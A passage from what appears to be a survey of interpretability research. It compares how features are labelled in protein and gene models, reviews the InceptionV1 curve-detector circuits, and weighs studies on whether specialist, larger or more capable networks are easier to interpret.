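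Researchers have also found features for known binding motifs in HyenaDNA, which has only a few million parameters and was trained only on the human genome. Features in both small and very large DNA models can evidently match part of a catalogue of known biology.

Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes dictionaries for both models in which 41–55% of the features have no ontology annotation. Its other main finding is that the features group genes in ways biologists recognise but contain little information about which genes control which others. Predicting what happens after a gene is switched off requires this regulatory information, which a high share of labelled features doesn't provide.

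### How the labelled share depends on the rule

A second study of the smallest ESM-2 model provides the most direct evidence that these percentages depend on the choice of method. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) labelled features by the local shape of the folded protein. For a 21-residue window around each residue, they calculated 44 numbers that describe properties such as curvature, twist and nearby contacts, along with rough information about the amino acids. They then trained a classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active.

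A feature counted as annotated if the prediction was significantly better than the one made after shuffling the active residues within each protein. By this test, 84–94% of the features, depending on the layer, could be annotated from shape alone. Adding InterPro labels, sequence motifs and position in the chain raised the total to 87–95%.

An annotation can pass such a test and still predict the feature poorly. The researchers also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.01 because features are active on only about 1% of residues. In the middle layer, the best of the three they report, only 18% of the features annotated by shape scored above 0.3, and 6% scored above 0.6.

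*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a large language model taught to fold proteins, uses a much longer list of labels, with 562 for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. Its rule labelled 13.7% of the active features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain by firing on a few residues of each member.

| Model | What counts as a label | Features with a label |
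|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | F1 above 0.5 for a Swiss-Prot concept, with recall per domain | Under 20% |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Any of several annotations does better than chance | 87–95% |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Local shape predicts the feature with a score above 0.3 | About 4–17% |
| RumiFold | A match with a Swiss-Prot annotation | 13.7% |
| Geneformer and scGPT | An ontology annotation | 45–59% |
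| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | A description written by GPT-5 | 100% |

The first three rows cover the same network and dictionaries of the same size, yet the share of features named ranges from about 4% to 95%. Readers can learn little about how interpretable a network is from a figure in this table unless they know the rule that produced it. They also can't compare these figures with the share for a general language model, because that model's labels would come from a different source and have to pass a different test.

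New kinds of annotation can still make labels more useful. Setlur and colleagues found four features with the same InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". In one protein, each was active on a different part of the domain, and their shape annotations distinguished them. An auditor who had only the InterPro labels might have mistaken the four for duplicates.

### What an unlabelled feature could be

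If fewer than 20% of the 10,240 features in each layer have a Swiss-Prot label, more than 8,000 do not. An unlabelled feature may be noise from the dictionary, a biological property missing from Swiss-Prot, or a concept that biologists have not thought of. The last two can be hard to tell apart, since an entry may be missing only because nobody has written it down yet.

In the study of Geneformer and scGPT, the researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the unlabelled features were noise. They found that between 95% and 98.5% of these features were active together with labelled ones, in groups they call modules. However, there were only 6 to 12 modules, which together covered at least 96% of all features, so almost any feature would have shared a module with labelled ones. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that features may be active together for statistical reasons unrelated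 to biology. When they instead looked for unlabelled features that shared top genes, only 2–3% formed clusters of their own.

The evidence for gaps in the catalogues is firmer. Simon and Zou examined a feature that responds to one residue in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing a label. A second feature revealed a missing annotation for a peptidase domain in the same way. A third suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has tested this in a laboratory.

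These cases show why a matching score can be too low. *RumiFold* counts every missing annotation as a negative, so it describes its scores as lower bounds. But the Nudix and peptidase features already had labels that were right for other proteins, so they added missing examples of known concepts rather than a new concept.

Researchers mostly have only hypotheses about features with no label. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used probes to find ESM-2 features that predict properties such as a protein's stability in heat or its location in the cell. Some of these features had no known function, and the researchers treat them as leads for biologists. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that pick out both residues already known to stabilise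 nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, and new candidates. Recovering the known residues makes the new candidates more credible but does not confirm them.

The closest case to an experimental confirmation concerns TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease whose function was unknown. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub says that ESMC's features showed similarities between TMEM65 and proteins that transport ions, and that experiments have since identified it as a sodium–calcium exchanger. The result is useful for biology, but it doesn't confirm the meaning of any unlabelled feature, because it rests on a resemblance between whole proteins and points to a category that was already known. Candido also thinks the models have probably learned things that scientists do not yet know, and calls ESMC an "alien intelligence".

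### Well-studied proteins and the rest

Biological databases contain only what biologists have had the time and reason to study. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 300,000 microbial proteins have a curated enzyme classification, out of at least a trillion thought to exist. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow.

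Labels therefore work best for proteins that people already understand, but a protein model is most useful for those they don't. Setlur and colleagues tested their shape annotations on proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment. These proteins have almost no database labels, but software can predict their shape. Between 64% and 91% of the features, depending on the layer, were active on at least some of these proteins, but the shape classifier reached a median score above 0.5 for only 2–4%. Shape annotations can extend slightly beyond proteins with database labels, although the predicted shapes are also less reliable for those proteins.

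Auditors also face the problem that the Gene Ontology lists what proteins do and has no terms for the mistakes a model might make. If a model had learned to rely on contamination in its training sequences, a feature for that contamination would match nothing in Swiss-Prot and end up among the thousands of unlabeled features. Worse, it might pass the cutoff for a protein family in which contamination was common, and be mislabeled as a feature for that family.

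Researchers can also build the expert vocabulary into the dictionary from the start. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that ordinary dictionary entries often still mix several concepts. They reserved some entries for named concepts, trained them on annotations and on relations from the ontology, and left the other entries free. The resulting entries matched the named concepts better than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

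Liu and colleagues found that the dictionary tended to rebuild the activations from the free entries and make little use of the named ones, so they added a rule that forces the named entries to contribute. The experts' concepts were apparently not the most convenient units for describing the network's activations. Similarly, dictionaries for Othello-GPT had failed to give each square its own entry.

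### Descriptions written by general models

Language models can describe features that match no database entry. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet data on proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual peak activations was 0.72.

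How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot barely correlated with how accurate its description was (0.11), so many unmatched features must respond to something people can put into words. One of them detects a spiral-shaped structure that appears in proteins with different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation. But the test used only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could identify the right proteins but the wrong residues. Claude also received database information about the new proteins, which makes the test easier for well-studied ones.

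The dictionary for the largest ESMC model takes this approach much further. It has 16,384 entries, 64 of which are active on any given residue. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5 agents wrote a description of every entry. They classified 3,096 entries as structural motifs, 2,984 as ligand-binding sites and 1,189 as catalytic functions. The paper's 11 named categories cover all but 271 entries.

Biologists may still not understand everything the dictionary found. Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* describe a cycle in which agents propose a description and check it against other proteins from Swiss-Prot. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that the process "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". If an entry represented a concept unknown to biologists, this process would probably describe it in terms of the nearest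 known one. It also gives fluent descriptions to features that the F1 method would leave blank, so readers may find it hard to tell which descriptions are weak.

Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists dictionaries with 8,192 to 131,072 entries, and the larger ones may split a concept such as "metal-binding site" across several entries. Only one of these dictionaries comes with written descriptions.

Hu and colleagues used it to predict which kind of reaction an enzyme catalyses. They trained a simple classifier on 3,894 enzymes from 161 classes and tested it on 974 others. Given only the 64 most active entries for each protein, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time, and adding the strengths of all the entries raised this to 85.6%. A standard search for similar sequences scored 80.5%. In a harder test, the researchers held out a whole class and had the classifier predict the broad type of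 reaction. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short fragments of the sequence.

The features clearly carry information about function, but these scores do not test the descriptions. The classifier does not use them, so its scores would be the same even if every description GPT-5 wrote were wrong. The description of the entry most informative about hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, offers some support because it mentions the arrangement of residues that many hydrolases use for this reaction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions may contain errors or oversimplifications, and recommend that experts review the most important ones, which would reintroduce some of the labour that automatic labelling was meant to save. In the nanobody study, interpreting individual features still depended heavily on manual work by experts.

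### Testing whether the model uses a feature

Neither a good label nor a successful probe establishes that the model uses a feature. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, makes the same point about attention. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

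Simon and Zou tested three ESM-2 features by intervening on them. These features respond to the repeating pattern in collagen, which has the amino acid glycine at every third position. The researchers took a short sequence with one visible glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. Strengthening the three features on the visible glycine raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position, although they had changed nothing there. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers strengthened them. These results fit the features' labels well. Simon and Zou chose this pattern because it was easy to measure, and they say that steering more complex concepts remains difficult.

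Setlur and colleagues tested features linked to protein shape in the small ESM-2 model, which does not output a structure but can predict which residues touch. As they gradually removed one feature associated with contacts between distant parts of the chain, the pattern of predicted contacts shifted steadily. In a larger test of 200 features in 947 proteins, a significant share had more effect on the relevant contacts than control features that were active about as often. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and warn that it may be circular, because most of the structures behind their labels came from another neural network, AlphaFold. They did check a small set of features against structures determined by experiment.

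In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) worked with the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. The structure predictor ESMFold is built on this version, so they could steer features and see how the full predicted structure changed.

Laboratory data offer a different check, one that few other fields have. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examined mutations that change a single amino acid. The more residues at which a mutation silenced a labelled feature, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory assays. The researchers had not used assay results to find or label the features, so the agreement supports the labels. For any given feature, an auditor would want both this evidence that it tracks something real in proteins and evidence, like that from the glycine experiment,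 that the model uses it.

None of this work traces how a model computes its output. According to Simon and Zou, it is still unexplored how features combine into circuits that predict contacts or identify binding sites. Researchers have traced parts of a chess network's reasoning from one square to another, even though they had far fewer named concepts to work with than Swiss-Prot offers.

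## Case studies of image classifiers

Researchers who studied image classifiers had no expert-made categories for the features in a vision network's middle layers, so they identified the features by experiment. They then read the weights connecting the features to work out how the network computes with them, which researchers seldom did for protein models, though they could name many of those models' features. From about 2018 to 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, used the image classifier approach to try to reverse-engineer a whole network.

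The network, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It is a specialist because its developers trained it only on labelled photographs for this task. But those photographs show subjects ranging from sandals to about a hundred kinds of dog, so it has to handle far more variety than a chess network does. If the diversity hypothesis is right, this variety should help interpretable features form.

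InceptionV1 has about 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a team to look at every one. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image, and an explanation of a neuron at one position holds at all the others.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team studied one family of ten neurons especially closely. These neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, and each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' behaviour, which *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines, and three concern the weights.

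One argument that a neuron detects curves relies on feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make the neuron as active as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images. Since the program adds only what raises the activation, this shows that curves cause the response. But the method finds only what causes the strongest responses, so it could miss other things that activate the neuron weakly.

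The researchers therefore also looked at ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons. His labels, "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", matched different levels of activation well. However, the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

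The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised what had activated the neuron in patches without an obvious curve, they often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it means using the neuron's own response to overrule the human label. The researchers did not report precision and recall because errors among the many weak cases would have dominated the recall.

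The team could control the input more closely by using drawings. Some simple drawn curves raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are fragile even though their label is correct.

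The last behavioural test rotated images that activated one of the neurons. As that neuron's response faded, the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. The ten neurons cover the circle of orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### How the network builds a curve detector

The remaining arguments come from the weights. Before the ReLU, the activation of a curve detector at position $p$ is

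$$a(p) = b + \sum_i \sum_d W_i(d)\,h_i(p+d)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the previous layer, $d$ runs over a 5-by-5 grid of positions, and $W_i(d)$ is the weight for that neuron at that position. The network actually computes this in two steps with a ReLU in between, which Olah and colleagues leave out when they multiply the weights together.

The first layers detect short edges, the next ones assemble these into lines and small curves, and the mixed3b neurons combine the small curves. When neuron $i$ is an earlier curve detector with an orientation similar to the mixed3b neuron's, the positive weights between them lie along an arc in the grid. When neuron $i$ has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The mixed3b neuron is therefore most active when every point along the arc contains a small piece of curve with the right orientation.

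Suppose five positions on the arc have a weight of 2 and $b$ is −5. If an earlier detector has an activation of 1 at all five positions, the total is 10 − 5 = 5. A line that matches the arc at only two positions gives 4 − 5 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The pattern of weights in a curve detector rotates with the detector's orientation, so researchers who understand one detector understand most of the family. Olah has said that such symmetries made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler. This advantage comes from the geometry of images, and a broadly trained vision model could have it too.

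The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which is consistent with the label "curve detector". Finally, the team set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their explanation. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the handmade neurons respond to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the originals do.

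Writing the weights for a copy is a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague explanation would not specify which weights to write. But similar responses to drawn curves do not show that the copy reproduces everything the original detectors do. Olah and colleagues say that the detectors have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and that their seven arguments do not rule out a rare second cause of activation. An auditor would care about such a cause, since some medical image classifiers have relied on markings unrelated to disease.

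### From a car detector to polysemantic neurons

Some later circuits were also readable. One spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each suppresses the other. The network then combines the two into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

Another circuit contains a fairly pure car detector, a neuron in the layer mixed4c. It receives input from neurons that detect windows and wheels, with weights that depend on position. Windows raise its activation when they are at the top of its field of view, and wheels raise it when they are at the bottom.

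The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the network spreads information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Sharing neurons does little harm here because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

This is a real example of two features sharing one dimension, as in the toy model. It is also better evidence of superposition than the mixed coordinates in protein models, because InceptionV1's neuron axes are privileged. Cars had their own neuron before the network mixed them with dogs.

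A network with a single task can therefore still have polysemantic neurons. This task required the network to recognise many unrelated things, and a classifier trained only on dogs would have no car features to combine with others in one neuron. But narrowing the subject may not eliminate polysemanticity. When researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that classifies aircraft, several of the autoencoder's entries matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but others were polysemantic.

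Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

### How much of the network they explained

The team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the total, into families such as "curves" and "colour contrast". Sorting a neuron is much less than explaining it, though. The researchers spent only a few minutes on some neurons and described some families as groupings of convenience. In mixed3b, the last of the five layers, many neurons had no simple description.

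The ten curve detectors make up 0.1% of InceptionV1's neurons. In 2021, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, around 1% as many as InceptionV1. Nobody measured how much of the network's accuracy the explained parts accounted for, so the share of its behaviour that has been explained is unknown. *Zoom In* describes its work as having "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

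Labour was one obstacle. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, and they say a complete investigation would fill a book. If every ten neurons took a team three months, all 10,000 would take 250 years. Most families would need much less time, because the basic function of a neuron is often clear at a glance, as it was for the curve detectors. The team spent those months checking its first impression, and an auditor can't skip that step.

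Some of the work carries over to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Olah also reported many familiar early features in CLIP, a broader model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, so researchers could reuse some of their earlier work on those layers. CLIP's later layers were very different, with neurons for abstract subjects such as regions of the world.

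Later layers are harder to interpret. A researcher can draw a thousand curves with a short program, but needs a three-dimensional model to generate a thousand dog heads. The circuits also pass through more layers, and more of the neurons are polysemantic. Choosing a label for a neuron becomes a matter of judgement too. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b seemed to detect upward curves, with confusing responses at two other angles, until the team noticed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

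The project also lost people when Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and, with several colleagues, helped start Anthropic, where they turned to large language models. The work on InceptionV1 stopped partly because priorities changed, so its incompleteness doesn't prove that the rest of the network can't be explained.

### Returning with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed mainly for language models, can separate the features that polysemantic neurons combine. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five early layers, with two to eight times as many entries as neurons. Some entries matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations between those, which the first survey had missed because no single neuron represented them.

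The dictionaries also separated some mixed neurons. One neuron that nobody had been able to classify broke down into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complicated edge patterns. A neuron that detected boundaries with fur on one side broke down into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The dictionary split a double curve neuron into a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that this remaining double curve was an error in the dictionary. When she trained two more dictionaries with stronger penalties on total activity, the double curve weakened and the single curves strengthened. This supports her suspicion but shows only that separate curves are the more economical description. In Othello, the most economical description had merged squares that a person would list separately.

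Gorton presents these results as examples and does not say what share of the entries she could interpret. From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 divides each layer into branches that process patches of different sizes. Gorton wrongly expected each feature to stay within one branch, so she trained the mixed3b dictionary on a single branch to save computation. When she later covered the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on that branch, and many features were spread widely across branches. The single-branch features are still valid, but that dictionary must have missed others.

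*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this work to later layers. It gives examples of similar features in branches with the same patch size from one layer to the next. Researchers could use these patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns do not explain how the later layers reach a classification.

Researchers have also automated some of the sorting. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, took the activations of mixed3b for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. She trained a dictionary to predict all 32 sets of activations from the set for the original image, so each entry describes how a feature changes as the image turns. The similarity of two entries is

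$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos\big(f_i,\; g(f_j)\big)$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the entries' directions and $g$ is any of the rotations and reflections. Two curve detectors with different orientations then count as nearly identical, because some rotation turns one into the other.

Grouping entries by this score largely reproduced the families that Olah's team had proposed by hand, and separated them more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. The method also revealed each feature's symmetry. A line detector's pattern repeats after half a turn, while a curve detector's repeats only after a full turn. The method does some of the work of sorting features, but people still have to identify what each family detects.

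### Counting features on a curve

The new curve detectors may not be separate features. Orientation varies continuously, and Gorton reports evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a smooth surface or loop in the space of activations. Ten neurons and a larger number of dictionary entries could then be two ways of dividing the same manifold. In that case, a bigger dictionary would keep producing "missing" curve detectors without revealing anything new about the network.

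*Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this problem on artificial data containing shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. No single dictionary entry could represent a whole curved shape, but groups of entries could. In related 2026 work on vision models, Goodfire trained dictionaries in which each entry is a small block of several directions, so one entry can represent an entire curved feature. If this works widely, researchers could label one "curve orientation" feature instead of dozens of detectors. The share of features named would also change, even though the network stayed the same.

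No one appears to have fully explained an image classifier of InceptionV1's size. The handmade curve detectors suggest a standard for a full explanation. Researchers would use their explanation to write a replacement for every part of the network, then show that the result classifies photographs about as well as the original. The later dictionaries have made more features visible but have not led to such a replacement.

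## Comparisons across models by breadth, capability and size

InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Olah drew a rough curve of how interpretability changes as models get stronger to explain observations like this. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

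The interpretability curve starts high because the coefficients of a simple model, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which can't fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as models approach human performance and their concepts become clearer. Past that point, Olah expected concepts to stay clear but become unfamiliar to humans, so the curve falls again.

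This curve relates interpretability to capability alone. If it is right, narrowing a model's training makes the model easier to interpret only by changing how capable it is. A chess network that beats every human would fall in the alien part of the curve no matter how narrow its training was, and a weak protein model could fall in the confused part.

### The dispute over the curve

Olah later commented on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a forum post about the dip in the curve. He wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still thought that some models become harder to understand and then easier. In his examples, a classifier for handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer but very hard with one. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet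 is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic.

The stronger models in this series were also trained on broader data, which go from ten digits to photographs in 1,000 classes. Size doesn't explain the last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, because the number of parameters falls from about 60 million to about 7 million.

Olah offered several other explanations. Small datasets are easy to memorise, and overfitting may make features harder to interpret, as it seemed to in CoinRun. The later models may have less superposition for some other reason. Overfitting and superposition could also be connected, because a feature that detects one memorised example is almost never active, which favours superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision. He suspected a mixture of causes. Someone building a specialist model would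 need a stronger model if weakness is the problem, more varied data if overfitting is, and perhaps a wider network if superposition is.

Neel Nanda, who led the first detailed study of modular addition, doubted that the dip exists in language models. He pointed out that tiny image networks are very hard to interpret, but one-layer language transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might belong with linear regression at the simple end of the curve, with today's large models still in the dip. That could be true, but nobody has a way to measure where a given model belongs on the curve, so the reply makes the curve very hard to refute.

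A commenter suggested that discrete inputs, such as words or numbers, suit clean algorithms, while an image network must first turn pixels into meaningful features. Chess positions and protein sequences are also discrete. Specialist models may therefore be easier to read partly because of their discrete inputs, an advantage that language models share.

Another commenter proposed measuring the total amount of capability people can explain, rather than the share. Researchers may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. In a larger model, both the explained and unexplained amounts could be greater.

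### Ratings of vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters to test whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret. Some were trained on about a million labelled ImageNet photographs, and two CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned images.

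Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Broader training made little difference, since the CLIP models scored much like models of similar design trained on ImageNet alone.

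The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When the researchers retested two of the models with images from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. Its probability of choosing correctly is

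$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that does not. $\Delta(q)$ is the image's average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human ratings. The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human averages for whole models and 0.80 for single units.

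This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower. Differences within a model were much larger. In GoogLeNet, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel picked out the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units that people had not yet rated, which averaged 0.99 and 0.63. An auditor would have to worry about the hard units whatever the model's average. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, ranked first of all 835 models, so the researchers who tried to reverse-engineer it were working with an unusually readable network.

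### A comparison at matched size

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two images. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for one model (ResNet-50) and 53.6% for another (ViT-B/32), because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Relative to these new baselines, ViT-B/32 did better, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

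Colin and colleagues therefore designed a different test. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and chose entries that mattered for classifying the same set of ImageNet pictures. Participants saw examples of what activated an entry and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture. A score of 50 is chance level. In a second task, other participants described entries in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

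| Model | Training | Median score for clicks | Variation explained by the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 72% |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 71% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 82% |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 90% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 80% |

All the models except ViT-S are similar in size. The four general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B, which had learned to classify labelled images, and their entries were harder to describe. This is some of the best evidence that specialists are easier to interpret.

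But the models also differed in whether they were trained on labels. A classifier's labels reflect the distinctions people care about, so the labels, rather than the narrow task, may make its features clearer. Consistent with this, models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do were more interpretable. AlphaZero and ESM-2 had no such labels, so they might not share this advantage. The test also used the kind of task that the labelled models had trained for.

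The best predictor was how concentrated an entry's activity was within a picture. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Changing the training objective may therefore close part of the gap without making a model less general.

Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlation was −0.48 between the click score and ImageNet accuracy, and −0.77 between the quality of descriptions and accuracy at outlining objects. Neither is statistically significant, but both are negative, which matches the result for 835 models, where the more accurate ones were less interpretable.

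People's confidence was also unreliable. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's entries, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score. An auditor who relied on feeling that they understood the features could easily trust the wrong model.

### Larger language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons, then tested the descriptions by having a language model predict the neurons' activations from them. Simon and Zou later used a similar test for ESM-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary of the 2023 work, reports that its scores on this test "plummet" as the model under study grows.

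This supports Nanda's side of the dispute, but the result may reflect the choice to study single neurons more than the models themselves. For one layer, neurons had an average score of 0.147. When the researchers searched for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. Those directions aren't typical of the layer, because the researchers optimised them for the score, but the layer evidently contained interpretable structure that single neurons didn't reveal.

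Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, help to explain why the average falls. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond alike in separately trained models. A pair qualifies if each neuron is the other's closest match among all the neurons in the other model. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta neurons followed

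$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $N$ is the total number of neurons. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about a fifth.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while neurons without a match in other models became less selective. One Rosetta neuron in a Pythia language model with 6.9 billion parameters could pick out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an $F_1$ of 0.98. Another neuron that activated on JavaScript, but had no match in other models, had an $F_1$ of 0.09. The Pythia models were all trained on the same mixture of data, so broader data can't explain why selectivity changed with size.

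This fits the commenter's distinction between the total and the share. A larger general model can have more clear neurons than a small one and still have a larger share that make no sense to an auditor. The measures of selectivity are only proxies, though, and matching single neurons misses features spread over many.

### The same picture from two networks

None of these comparisons keeps the task and the network's layout fixed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, did so with networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network computes

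$$(h, s, v) = f(x, y, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the position of a pixel and $h$, $s$ and $v$ are its hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can plot each neuron's activation the same way, which shows everything that the neuron ever does.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. The program then made altered copies of the networks that generated those pictures. Over many generations, this process led to a picture of a skull, without anyone having to aim for a particular result. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

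The two networks represented the skull very differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, neurons showed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing its weights distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

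The researchers tested whether the trained network held the same tidy features along directions that don't line up with its neurons, which would have made the difference an illusion. The disorder remained when they looked at the main directions of variation and when they changed weights along random directions. They also repeated the comparison with two other pictures and with ordinary ReLU networks.

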